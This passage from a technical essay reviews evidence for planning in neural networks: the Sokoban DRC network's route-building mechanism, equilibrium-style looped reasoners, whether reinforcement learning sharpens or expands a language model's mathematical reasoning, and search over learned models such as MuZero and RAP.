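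Together, the predictions for all squares form a map of the intended routes. When Bush and colleagues made the network stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra passes through its layers, the map predicted its later actions better. In their examples, routes grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets at the same time. Sometimes the network replaces a blocked route with a longer one. This evidence that the network evaluates routes comes from selected examples, so it is weaker than the probe results.

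To test whether the map controls the actions, researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations on the short route and added a single arrow at the start of the long route. If the network used these activations to plan, it should take the long route.

| Network layer | Player takes the long route | Same test with random directions | Box takes the long route | Same test with random directions |
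|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Bush and colleagues supplied only the first arrow of the long route, and in their examples the network filled in the rest. It is not obvious why a network that had only stored complete solutions would do this. They also tested copies of the network saved during the first 50 million training steps, and found that it began to benefit from thinking time at about the time its plans could be reliably decoded with the probes.

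### How the Sokoban network builds a plan

Taufeeque and colleagues went further and found much of the mechanism in the weights. The network's memory has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers the size of the board. In 59 of them, a high number on a square means the player or a box will move from that square in a particular direction. For example, one channel marks the squares from which a box will go right. Erasing the stored contents of these 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

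The network builds a plan in several steps:

1. It marks a few squares next to each box and each target.
2. On every pass, its weights extend these marks by a square or so, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Other weights let a route turn a corner.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. These spread back along a route that runs into them and erase it, which leaves room for another.
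4. Where two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Taufeeque and colleagues checked the last step on a level with two equally good routes. Normally only one route stays active for long, but when they removed the weights that connect the two directions, both stayed active.

This largely answers the objection from learned associations, at least for this network. The weights that extend a route are the same on every square, so they act as a small learned model of how a move changes a position, and the network can combine them into routes that did not occur in training. The network was trained on 10×10 boards, but Taufeeque and colleagues got it to solve a 40×40 level by multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4, which kept longer routes stable. They found the main parts of the mechanism in four other networks trained from different random starts. Their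 account is incomplete, though, and 21 channels still have no clear interpretation.

The network's search is unusual because it compares routes without calculating their lengths, even though the training reward subtracts 0.1 for every step. It tends to take the shorter route because the two ends of a short route meet first. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this mechanism to make it take the longer of two routes.

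They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser and that its learned goal differs harmlessly from the reward it was trained on. Calling it a mesa-optimiser is reasonable if planning within one game is enough. Every level places the targets differently, so the network is retargetable to new positions. But nobody has shown that it can be given a different kind of goal, such as keeping the boxes away from the targets, so it falls well short of the reusable search module that johnswentworth expects. The network's grid of memory cells also suits a game played on a grid. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different game and in a network without recurrence, but they leave open whether an ordinary network would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

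### Networks that repeat one update

The DRC repeats its layers three times per action, while several newer designs repeat a learned update many more times on a single problem. In *The Given and the Found*, lukstafi published a comparison, written by the language model Claude Opus 4.7, of four such designs: Equilibrium Reasoners, the Lattice Deduction Transformer, GRAM (Generative Recursive Reasoning) and Attractor Models. The essay is a second-hand account, so its figures are less reliable than those from the Leela and Sokoban papers.

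An Equilibrium Reasoner starts with a hidden state z, a list of numbers that stands for its current guess, and updates it repeatedly while looking at the puzzle x:

zₖ₊₁ = f(zₖ; x)

The function f is a small network that uses the same weights at every update. After the last update, the system turns the state into an answer, such as a completed Sudoku grid. Ideally, training gives f attractors, which are states that nearby states move towards, and these correspond to correct solutions. The residual, ‖f(z; x) − z‖, is the size of the next change and shows how close the state is to settling.

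After training on about a thousand examples, an ordinary network of 42 blocks solved 2.6% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles, while a network of two blocks applied 21 times solved 32.6%. Both carry out 42 block computations per puzzle, but the second has about a twenty-first of the parameters, so the improvement comes from repeating the same weights and not from extra computation. The full system trained with 16 updates and, according to the essay, solved over 99% when run for the equivalent of about 40,000 layers at test time.

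More updates don't always help, because a state can settle on a wrong answer. A toy update with one number shows how:

zₖ₊₁ = 1.5zₖ − 0.5zₖ³

Suppose z = 1 is the right answer and z = −1 is a wrong one. Starting from 0.1, the updates give about 0.15, 0.22, 0.33 and so on toward 1. Starting from −0.1, they give the same numbers with a minus sign. After nine updates the state is within 0.00001 of −1 and the residual is nearly zero, just as it would be for the right answer. Further updates only bring the state closer to the wrong answer.

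A low residual shows that an answer is stable under the learned update, but a stable answer is correct only if training has made it so. When Equilibrium Reasoners were trained without special measures, choosing the run with the lowest residual from several starting states gave worse results than a majority vote. The remedy was to train with random starting states and noise added to the updates, which makes a run less likely to get stuck in a wrong attractor. On a maze task, this raised accuracy from 44.9% to 82.2% with the same training compute.

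A program can easily catch a wrong Sudoku answer by checking the finished grid against the rules. Without such a check, the residual is the only signal, and it can be misleading.

A single run may not be a search. It revises one state, and the essay gives no evidence that this state holds competing solutions the way the DRC's memory holds competing routes. Running the update from many starting states and picking one of the results is a search, but the surrounding program picks the result.

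The Lattice Deduction Transformer is closer to a conventional solver. It keeps a set of possible digits for each Sudoku cell, and each update can only remove digits. When deduction gets stuck, the system guesses a digit and continues. According to lukstafi's essay, it either returns a correct answer or gives none. A trained network could remove the right digit, so this guarantee presumably also depends on checking the result. As training continues, the system solves more puzzles by deduction alone, and the puzzles that still need guesses take fewer passes.

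GRAM adds randomness to the updates so that different runs can reach different answers. Without it, the same starting state would always lead to the same answer. The randomness suits problems with several correct solutions, such as placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another.

Attractor Models are language models that refine a first guess through repeated updates. During training, the first guess moves closer to the state where the updates would settle, until removing the updates reduces quality only slightly.

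## What reinforcement learning adds to a language model

If reinforcement learning only stores the results of a search over answers that a language model can already give, then the base model should match the trained model when sampled enough times. Since 2025, researchers have tested this prediction on mathematics problems, with conflicting results.

### Pass@k and crossing curves

Most of these tests use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, as in best-of-n sampling. For example, training might change a base model's success rates on two problems from 0.30 and 0.05 to 0.90 and 0.

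| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.175 | 0.450 |
| 4 | 0.473 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.529 | 0.500 |
| 16 | 0.778 | 0.500 |
| 64 | 0.981 | 0.500 |

The trained model is far better on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it when each gets five attempts. Pass@1 is the average success rate, so a model can raise it by becoming more reliable on problems it can already solve sometimes. With many attempts, reliability hardly matters, and the pass@k curve mostly shows how many problems the model can solve at all.

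Researchers usually estimate pass@k by drawing n ≥ k samples per problem and counting the correct ones, c. The estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. A problem with one correct answer in 512 samples therefore has an estimated pass@256 of 0.5.

Pass@k assumes that something can pick out the correct answer. A test suite can do this for a program, but someone with 64 different answers to a mathematics problem may not know which to believe. Two models with the same pass@64 can therefore differ greatly in usefulness.

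### The evidence for sharpening

Yue and colleagues (2025) are usually cited for the view that RLVR only sharpens. They found that base models catch up with their trained versions at large k, and concluded that training mainly makes it quicker to sample reasoning the base model already had. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, saw the same pattern in Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they trained with GRPO. This common RLVR method samples a group of answers to each problem and scores each answer by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

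The evaluation used the 120 problems from the 2022–2025 editions of AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students. Training raised pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, from 10.3% to 19.8%. The trained model led by more than eight percentage points at up to 64 attempts per problem, but at 256 attempts it solved 61.4% of the problems and the base model solved 61.6%.

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) selected 29 grade-school word problems from the GSM8K benchmark. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model always chose its most probable next token, it got these problems wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. They then sampled the model from before reinforcement learning 64 times on each problem, and it solved all 29 at least once. Its average success rate on a single sample was 23.5%.

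Some of the gain from training may come from better formatting rather than better reasoning. In a short GRPO run on another small model, Du and colleagues found that training raised accuracy from 5.0% to 17.5% when they counted only correct answers in the required format. Accuracy changed much less when they ignored the format. They identified features in the model's activations that training had strengthened, mostly related to layout, such as paragraph breaks and the edges of formulas. Adding these features to the untrained model's activations raised its accuracy to 19.2% by the strict measure, about the same as training did.

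### Power sampling

If training only makes a model more confident in its existing preferences, it should be possible to get the same gain without any rewards. Karan and Du (2025) proposed a way to do this, called power sampling. It draws answers from the base model's distribution raised to a power α and rescaled:

p_α(y | x) ∝ p(y | x)^α

With α = 4, an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. This is the exponential tilt again, with the model's own log-probability as the reward.

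Lowering the temperature of each token choice, the usual way to make a model less random, doesn't have the same effect as power sampling. Suppose a model starts its answer with one of two words, picking the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. The first word has ten equally likely continuations, and the second has only one. Each of those ten answers has a probability of 0.06, and the single answer has 0.40. With α = 4, power sampling returns the single answer 99.5% of the time. Sharpening each word choice separately by the same amount would pick the first word 84% of the time, because the continuations don't affect that choice.

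There are too many possible answers to compute p_α directly, so the method starts from a sampled answer and repeatedly rewrites parts of it. It accepts or rejects each rewrite based on the probabilities of the old and new versions under the base model. Karan and Du reported results close to GRPO's on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, compared this kind of sharpening with training on task rewards. They used the same reinforcement learning code for both and changed only the reward. Task-reward training rewarded correct answers, while sharpening rewarded answers to which the starting model assigned a high probability.

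The original Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 58.3% on MATH-500. Power sampling raised this to 65.8%, and training that rewarded correct answers raised it to 66.9%. Beam search, which looks for the single most probable answer, did best with 69.2%. Training that rewarded probable answers peaked at 63.5%, but accuracy then fell to 19.6% even though the reward kept rising.

The collapse happened because longer answers are less probable. A sequence of ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each is about 8,000 times as probable as a sequence of a thousand tokens with a probability of 0.99 each. A model trained to produce probable text therefore learns to stop early. When Mittal and colleagues removed the advantage of stopping early, the final accuracy was 60.0%.

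With a 4-billion-parameter model on harder competition problems, power sampling and beam search did worse than ordinary sampling. Training for correctness did best and also raised pass@k. But all the models in this comparison had already been instruction-tuned after pre-training.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar divide between easy and hard problems. On MATH-500, power sampling raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 71.1% to 73.5%, while the GRPO-trained model scored 84.4%. On AIME, power sampling gave no consistent gain. It scored 9.6% on the 2024 problems, compared with 10.0% for ordinary sampling and 16.7% for always choosing the most probable token. It also raised the share of AIME responses that never reached a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%. The researchers tested only α = 4 and a limit of 8,192 tokens, so other settings might do better.

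These results count against a narrow version of the sharpening view, in which training only makes the model favour its most probable answers. They don't refute Yue and colleagues' claim that the correct answers were already among the base model's samples. A reward for correctness adds information about which of those samples are right, which the base model's probabilities don't contain.

### How training can lose rare correct answers

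In the two-problem example, training reduced one success rate from 0.05 to 0. This can happen even though training never penalises a correct answer on that problem. As *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) points out, RLVR gets no useful signal from a problem if every answer in the group is wrong, which is common when correct answers are rare. Meanwhile, training makes other answers more probable, and since probabilities add up to 1, an answer that never comes up tends to become less probable.

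*Amortized Reasoning Tree Search* gives a formula for this decline. If a correct answer y isn't in the current batch, its probability after the update is

π_new(y) = π_old(y) / (1 + δ)

where δ is positive and grows with the probability and reward of the answers that are in the batch. If δ were 0.01 at every step, an answer that never appeared would keep only a twentieth of its probability after 300 steps.

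The derivation assumes that reinforcing one answer doesn't raise the probability of similar answers. This is a strong assumption, because real networks share parameters between answers. For example, learning a method on an easy problem can make the network more likely to use it on a hard one.

The paper also reports an experiment with Qwen-2.5-7B that drew 64 answers to each MATH-500 problem, ran 300 steps of GRPO on this fixed collection, and tracked the probability of the correct answers. The two most probable correct answers to each problem became about 1.6 times as probable on average, while the two least probable became about 0.3 times as probable. On problems with at most two correct answers in the collection, the probability of those answers fell to about 0.4 times its original value.

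The paper calls this extinction, but for a 500-token answer, a fall to 0.3 times the original probability is an average drop of only about 0.2% per token. A particular wording can also become rarer while the model gets better at the problem, if the model now reaches the answer another way. These answers also came from the training collection, so a formula for answers that training never sees doesn't obviously explain their decline.

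More direct evidence comes from problems that a GRPO-trained model failed in all 16 attempts. The paper's figures imply that the base model solved about 19% of them within 16 attempts. Some of this gap is a selection effect, because choosing problems that one model failed would favour the other even if the two were equally good.

### Maximum likelihood and hard problems

The loss of rare answers may be partly due to the training objective. Ordinary RLVR maximises the average success rate, so raising the rate on one problem from 0.90 to 0.95 counts as much as raising it on another from 0 to 0.05. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes maximising the average logarithm of the success rate instead, which is how developers normally train networks to classify images or predict text.

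The logarithm has a close connection with pass@k. For a success rate p between 0 and 1,

log p = −Σₖ (1 − p)ᵏ / k

where k runs over 1, 2, 3 and so on. Since (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that k attempts all fail, it equals 1 − pass@k. Taking gradients of both sides gives

∇ log p = Σₖ (1/k) · ∇ pass@k

Maximising log p therefore improves pass@k for every k at once, with less weight on larger k. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the k = 1 term, ∇ pass@1.

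The later terms matter most on hard problems. The term for k is (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ · ∇p. If p = 0.5, each term is half the one before, and they add up to 2∇p. If p = 0.01, each term is only 1% smaller than the one before, and they add up to 100∇p. In general the sum is ∇p / p, so a problem gets more weight the less often the model solves it.

The weight that multiplies ∇p under each method is:

| Success rate | Ordinary objective | GRPO | First 16 terms | Full log p |
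|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 100 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 10.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

GRPO also gives extra weight to hard problems, because it divides by the standard deviation. But it gives a problem the model solves 99% of the time as much weight as one it solves 1% of the time. The paper conjectures that this contributes to sharpening when the training set contains many easy problems.

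REINFORCE adds up the gradients of the successful attempts and divides by the total number of attempts. The new method makes a small change to the program, dividing by the number of successes instead. With N attempts per problem, this gives the first N terms of the sum on average, so drawing more samples brings the objective closer to log p as well as reducing noise.

The paper reports results for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, each trained on about 50,000 mathematics problems and tested on four benchmarks. In seven of the eight model-benchmark pairs, the new method raised pass@k above both the base model and the GRPO-trained model, whereas GRPO lowered it at large k. In a longer test, which trained a 360-million-parameter model on GSM8K for up to 50 passes through the data, only the new method kept pass@k above the base model's for much of the run. Training on right-or-wrong rewards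 therefore need not lower pass@k.

However, like GRPO, the new method learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails.

### Reinforcement learning before fine-tuning

Other evidence for expansion comes from changing when reinforcement learning starts or how long it lasts. *ProRL* (2025) reports that prolonged reinforcement learning can widen the range of problems a model solves. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, started earlier, applying GRPO to copies of a 1-billion-parameter model saved during its pre-training on 50 billion tokens. Developers normally apply reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate written solutions.

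After only 4 billion tokens of pre-training, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. These figures exclude runs from the earliest copies that failed to improve. Applied directly to a pre-trained copy, reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When supervised fine-tuning came first, it raised pass@32 substantially, and reinforcement learning then lowered pass@32 slightly while still raising pass@1. Bansal and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, so the model had little left to discover during reinforcement learning.

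They count any increase in pass@k at large k as expansion, but 32 attempts are too few to show that a model can solve new kinds of problem. If training raises a success rate from 0.5% to 5%, pass@32 rises from 15% to 81%, although the untrained model would also have solved the problem with a few hundred attempts. By this test, the trained Qwen3-4B model that Zhang and colleagues studied would also show expansion, since it was well ahead of its base model at 16 and 64 attempts. Its lead disappeared at 256 attempts, even though it too had no supervised fine-tuning.

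### Borrowing tokens from the trained model

To find out which changes produce the gain, Zhang and colleagues gave the base model parts of the trained model's behaviour. In their main experiment, RL-replace, a program compares the two models' most probable next tokens given the text so far. If they differ, the program writes the trained model's token. Otherwise it samples a token from the base model.

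The results on the 120 AIME problems, with 16 attempts at each, were:

| Method | Pass@1 | Share of the training gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 0 |
| First word "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| "Alright", then the base model's own top token wherever the two differ | 14.7% | 51% |
| Trained model's token wherever the two differ | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

The program took only about 4% of its tokens from the trained model but recovered 90.5% of the gain (95% confidence interval: 77% to 109%). On MATH-500, it recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain for three pairs of models, including one from the Llama family.

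Changing 4 per cent of the tokens, about 250 in an average response, can redirect a whole solution because each change alters the context for everything after it. With these changes, responses grew from about 3,200 tokens to 6,200, close to the trained model's 6,500.

The trained model typically opens with "Alright, I have this problem". Making the base model start with just "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain, and adding the next word, "I", gave no further improvement. The base model's training data probably contains long worked solutions that begin with "Alright", so the word makes it continue in that style.

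The later tokens contributed more, adding 5.2 percentage points to the result from the opening alone. Some of them start a check instead of a conclusion. In one successful response, the trained model's "Wait" comes after a total of 809 and is followed by a question about whether some cases were counted twice. But most replacements are harder to interpret. In 38 successful responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, about three quarters of the replacements changed ordinary content words, and words such as "Wait" and "Alright" made up only about 2%.

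Zhang and colleagues also tried inserting the reflective words by rule. One rule made the base model write "Wait" whenever it was about to start a new section after a formula, which lowered pass@1 to 4.5%. Another rule inserted "Wait" whenever it was among the model's five most probable next tokens. All 282 responses with six or more of these insertions were wrong, although the trained model uses the word nearly six times per response.

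This fits the view of Venhoff and colleagues (2025) that base models can already reason and that training mainly teaches them when to do so. It doesn't test that view directly, because the rules were crude and most of the useful replacements had nothing to do with reflection. Zhang and colleagues suggest keeping only the trained model's reflective words, in the places where it chose them, and comparing the result with a rule that inserts such words equally often. They also report that the base model's confidence already indicates fairly well where training will change its choices, though finding the right token for those places is harder.

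### More attempts with borrowed tokens

The mixed program also did well with many attempts:

| | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@64 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, RL-replace | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 19.8% | 38.6% | 50.2% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 28.3% | 50.1% | 57.4% | 66.8% |
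| Qwen3-8B, RL-replace | 27.2% | 51.7% | 58.3% | 72.5% |

For the 4-billion-parameter model, the lead of 6.1 points over the trained model at 256 attempts has a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 11.0. The lead of 5.9 points over the base model is less certain, since its interval runs from −0.3 to 10.7. Each attempt also takes more compute because both models have to run at every token.

The mixed program probably leads because it keeps more of the base model's variety. Among 16 responses to the same problem, the base model produces 15.6 different openings on average, the mixed program 9.7 and the trained model only 3.2. When the trained model generated 92% of the responses in full and the base model generated the rest, pass@1 was the same as for RL-replace, but pass@256 was only 61.5%. The benefit therefore depends on combining the models within a response.

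So the trained model's pass@256 understates what training added. Its token choices are useful on many problems, but its attempts are so similar to each other that extra ones help less. This doesn't show that training created reasoning the base model could never produce, because most of the text in the successful responses came from the base model.

### Why unsolved doesn't mean impossible

A model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. If its success rate is one in a thousand, it fails all 256 attempts 77% of the time. At the 95% confidence level, 256 straight failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 1.2%, and 64 straight failures with a rate as high as 4.6%.

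The sampling settings can also hide correct answers. Zhang and colleagues used top-p sampling, which at every step keeps the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability and discards the rest. A solution that needs a discarded token can never appear, however many samples they draw, even though the model gives it some probability.

A model can give a correct answer without being able to solve the problem. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has a 23% chance of guessing the right answer at least once in 256 attempts. A base model's pass@256 may therefore include some problems for which the model never wrote a valid solution.

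A language model gives every text some probability, so any claim that reinforcement learning expands what the model can solve needs to specify a number of attempts. Suppose a solution depends on ten decisions, and the base model makes each correctly with probability 0.2. It will find the solution about once in ten million attempts. If training raises each probability to 0.8, the success rate rises to about 11%. The base model could already take every step, but nobody would have found the whole solution by sampling from it, so it would be misleading to say that training added nothing.

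### Reconciling the results

Training on that problem alone would almost never produce a success to learn from. But easier problems may need only two or three of the same decisions, and a model that practises on them can later combine what it has learned. The mix of training problems therefore helps determine whether reinforcement learning sharpens the model's abilities or expands them. If the model already solves most of the problems, training can do little except make it more reliable.

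The gain from reinforcement learning also depends on what the base model learned beforehand. Bansal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning worked less well on the harder problems of the MATH benchmark than on GSM8K. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to pre-training increased the gain from reinforcement learning much more than making the model four times as large. Models such as Qwen3 seem to have been trained on many worked solutions before reinforcement learning begins, so it has more existing ability to bring out, though perhaps less to discover.

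The length of training may explain some of the remaining disagreement. In the experiments by Du and colleagues, about 86% of the change in the strengthened features came in the first 50 steps, when the model was mostly learning the required format. Training for another 2,000 steps from an apparent plateau raised accuracy, ignoring formatting, from 30.0% to 40.8%. A study that stops early could miss most of the improvement in reasoning. This result fits the claim in *ProRL*, though higher accuracy on single attempts doesn't by itself show expansion.

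All the models in the 2026 experiments were small and open, with at most 8 billion parameters, and nearly all the tasks were in mathematics. Bansal and colleagues used models of 1 and 4 billion parameters and left open whether their results hold for the largest models.

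## Searching over a learned model, in games and in language

RLVR trains a language model on whole answers, without a search tree and without explicitly predicting where each step will lead. Developers have tried to add both, hoping to repeat AlphaZero's success outside board games. But AlphaZero's programmers gave it the exact rules, an advantage that is rare elsewhere. A program that has to learn what its actions do can search only over its own predictions, some of which will be wrong.

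### MuZero's three functions

MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, plays chess, shogi and Go as well as AlphaZero without knowing the rules in advance. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three functions, which are neural networks that train together:

- The representation function h turns the observations so far, such as board positions or frames of a video game, into a hidden state: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ).
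- The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and an imagined action, and returns a reward and the next hidden state: rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
- The prediction function f takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value: pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ).

The search is much like AlphaZero's. The program applies h once, to the current position. It then applies g for every move it simulates, and f to each new hidden state to get a prior and a value.

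To train the functions, the program takes a stretch of recorded play, encodes the first position and applies g to the five actions that it actually took next. It then minimises this loss:

loss = Σₖ [ ℓʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + ℓᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + ℓᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ) ] + c‖θ‖²

The three ℓ terms measure errors in the reward, the value and the policy. u is the reward that the program received, z is the result of the game (or, in video games, the rewards over the next few steps plus the search's estimate of the rest), and π is the search policy at that point in the recording. The last term penalizes large weights. No term in the loss trains g to predict the next board or image, so the hidden state can take any form that gives good predictions of rewards, values and policies.

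In Go, MuZero's learned model was good enough to replace the rules. MuZero trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds per move, but it matched AlphaZero when both had ten seconds. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, compared with 1,921% for the best earlier program, which was model-free. More search helped much less on Atari than in Go. Scores rose slightly with more simulations and levelled off at around 100, and MuZero played well even using only its policy network.

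### Value equivalence

A model is value equivalent if planning with it gives the same values as planning in the real environment. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, use a definition by Grimm and colleagues that depends on a set of policies Π and a set of value functions V. For one step, the definition requires

E_model[ R + γ · v(S′) ] = E_real[ R + γ · v(S′) ]

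in every state, for every policy in Π and every function v in V. Both sides average over the policy's choice of action. The left side uses the model's reward and next state, and the right side uses the real ones. Stricter versions require the two sides to agree after several steps.

If the disks in the Tower of Hanoi changed colour whenever they moved, a model that predicts the next image would have to predict the colours too. A value-equivalent model could ignore them, because they don't affect how many moves remain. This saves a lot of work in a video game, where most of the picture doesn't matter.

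A model that had learned to ignore colour would be no help if the goal changed to a solution in which the large disk ends up red.

How strict the definition is also depends on Π. If Π contains every deterministic policy and the model stays accurate over any number of steps, planning with the model can find an optimal policy. If Π contains only one policy, the model can meet the definition and still be wrong about every action that policy never takes. MuZero learns from games it played itself, so its training data covers few of the policies that a search might evaluate.

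### Where MuZero's model is accurate

He and colleagues tested this on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. They trained 20 or 30 copies of MuZero on each task, then compared the rewards the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence actually earned.

The predictions were very accurate for the next step or two but got worse further ahead, even for the policy that had gathered the training data. They were also worse for sequences that this policy was unlikely to choose. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training were badly wrong about the better policies that the same program learned later. A search can't select a better policy if its model's predictions don't show that the policy is better.

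To isolate the model's contribution, He and colleagues removed the value network and estimated values by playing out random actions inside the model. When they also gave all actions equal prior probability instead of using the policy network's prior, the search worked to some extent on the pole task and failed completely on the other two. With the policy prior restored, planning beat the policy network in the pole and spacecraft tasks, though the improvement was much smaller than with the true rules. In Breakout, planning never beat the policy network.

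The prior helps partly because it keeps the search on actions whose outcomes the model predicts accurately. In the pole task, He and colleagues found that simulated trajectories had smaller prediction errors with the prior than without it.

A bigger search over a learned model can choose worse moves. Suppose a position offers two actions, which the model values at 0.5 and 0.6. The first value is right, but the second is far too high because the program rarely took that action in training. With 50 simulations, c = 1.25 and equal priors, the bad action gets about 64% of the visits under the formula that Grill and colleagues derived for AlphaZero's search. If its prior is 0.01, it gets only about 2%. But with the same prior and 10,000 simulations, its share rises to 88%, because the prior's influence fades as the search grows.

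He and colleagues suspect that MuZero's model mainly gives the networks a richer way to represent values and policies, and does less to find new policies. Their test was harsher than normal play because it left out the value network. Some later versions of MuZero also train the model differently. EfficientZero, described in the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), adds a loss that pushes each predicted hidden state towards the encoding of the state that followed.

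### Planning in training and in play

MuZero searches both while it trains and when it plays afterwards. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) tested these uses separately on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, Sokoban and 9×9 Go. In the table, 0% is the score of an untrained policy and 100% is the score of the full MuZero program.

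| Where the program uses its full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looks one step ahead to compute training targets) | 46.7% |
| Training targets only | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training only | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing actions after training | 100% |

So most of the benefit came during training, when search gave the policy better targets to imitate and led the program to more useful situations to learn from. After training, search made a large difference only in Go and in Acrobot, the task of swinging up a two-part pendulum. This fits the storage claim for most of these tasks, but in Go, as in chess, searching at every move still helps.

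Programs that searched only two steps ahead during training still learned fairly strong policies, even in Sokoban and Go. Hamrick and colleagues take this as a sign that popular test environments demand less reasoning than people assume.

They also gave trained programs more simulations than the programs had used in training. At 625 simulations, the median score was 4.7 points lower than with the usual number. When an exact simulator replaced the learned model, searches of 25 to 625 simulations scored only about 2 points above the usual result, so extra search was not very useful even without prediction errors.

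The value function was another limit. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced MCTS with breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn and ignores the prior, scores collapsed even with the exact simulator. The value function was trained on positions that the policy reached, and its estimates were poor for positions that followed unlikely actions. In Sokoban, choosing the highest-valued of the five possible actions worked much worse than following the policy.

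Planning also helped little with unfamiliar problems. Programs trained on a few mazes in a simplified Pac-Man game did somewhat better on new mazes when they could search with the exact simulator, but they still did far worse than programs that had trained on the new mazes.

### A language model as its own simulator

A language model's training text contains many descriptions of what follows from what, so it might serve as the learned model without further training. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) uses one language model for every part of a tree search. Its method, Reasoning via Planning (RAP), prompts the model to propose several next steps, then prompts it again to predict the state that each step leads to. The score for a step can combine the probability the model assigns to it, how consistently the model predicts the resulting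 state, and the probability of "Yes" when the prompt asks whether the step is correct. MCTS uses these scores to decide which branch to extend.

What counts as a state depends on the task. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking blocks, a state describes where the blocks are. In a mathematics problem, a state is the set of quantities worked out so far, and a step is a smaller question whose answer adds another quantity.

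Hao and colleagues tested RAP on Blocksworld with LLaMA-33B, a language model from early 2023. The columns show the number of moves in the shortest solution.

| Method | 2 moves | 4 moves | 6 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| At least one of ten chains correct | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| RAP, 10 iterations | 100% | 86% | 26% |
| RAP, 20 iterations | 100% | 88% | 42% |
| GPT-4, one chain of thought | 50% | 63% | 40% |

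RAP did much better than ten separate attempts, but it also had information that the single chains lacked. A program listed the legal moves at each state, and part of the score was the number of goal conditions that the predicted state met. The table therefore shows the combined effect of search, legal moves and a reliable measure of progress.

On the GSM8K word problems, where RAP had no such help, the advantage was smaller. With ten iterations, RAP answered 48.6% of the problems correctly, or 51.6% when it combined the answers from all ten. Taking the most common answer from ten separate chains gave 46.8%. RAP calls the language model several times per iteration, so the methods did not use equal amounts of computation.

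This kind of search can fail when the language model gets the rules wrong. In early tests for *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026), a one-billion-parameter language model proposed invalid steps in the Game of 24 more than 40% of the time, and the paper left that puzzle out of its comparison of search methods.

Other programs use the same idea where no one can supply exact rules. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes WebDreamer, in which a language model predicts the web page each click would lead to before the program clicks. WebDreamer beat programs that chose actions without looking ahead. In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025), the program keeps a working description of a game's rules in text, and the language model uses it to predict the next state and reward in words. *World Models* leaves open whether knowledge from text is enough for reliable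 planning or whether a program must also learn from the effects of its own actions.

### Why tree search transfers poorly to text

MCTS depends on visiting the same move repeatedly, which seldom happens with a language model. In Go, different orders of moves often lead to the same position, and Jang points out on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a program can merge these branches. Branches can rarely be merged this way in text.

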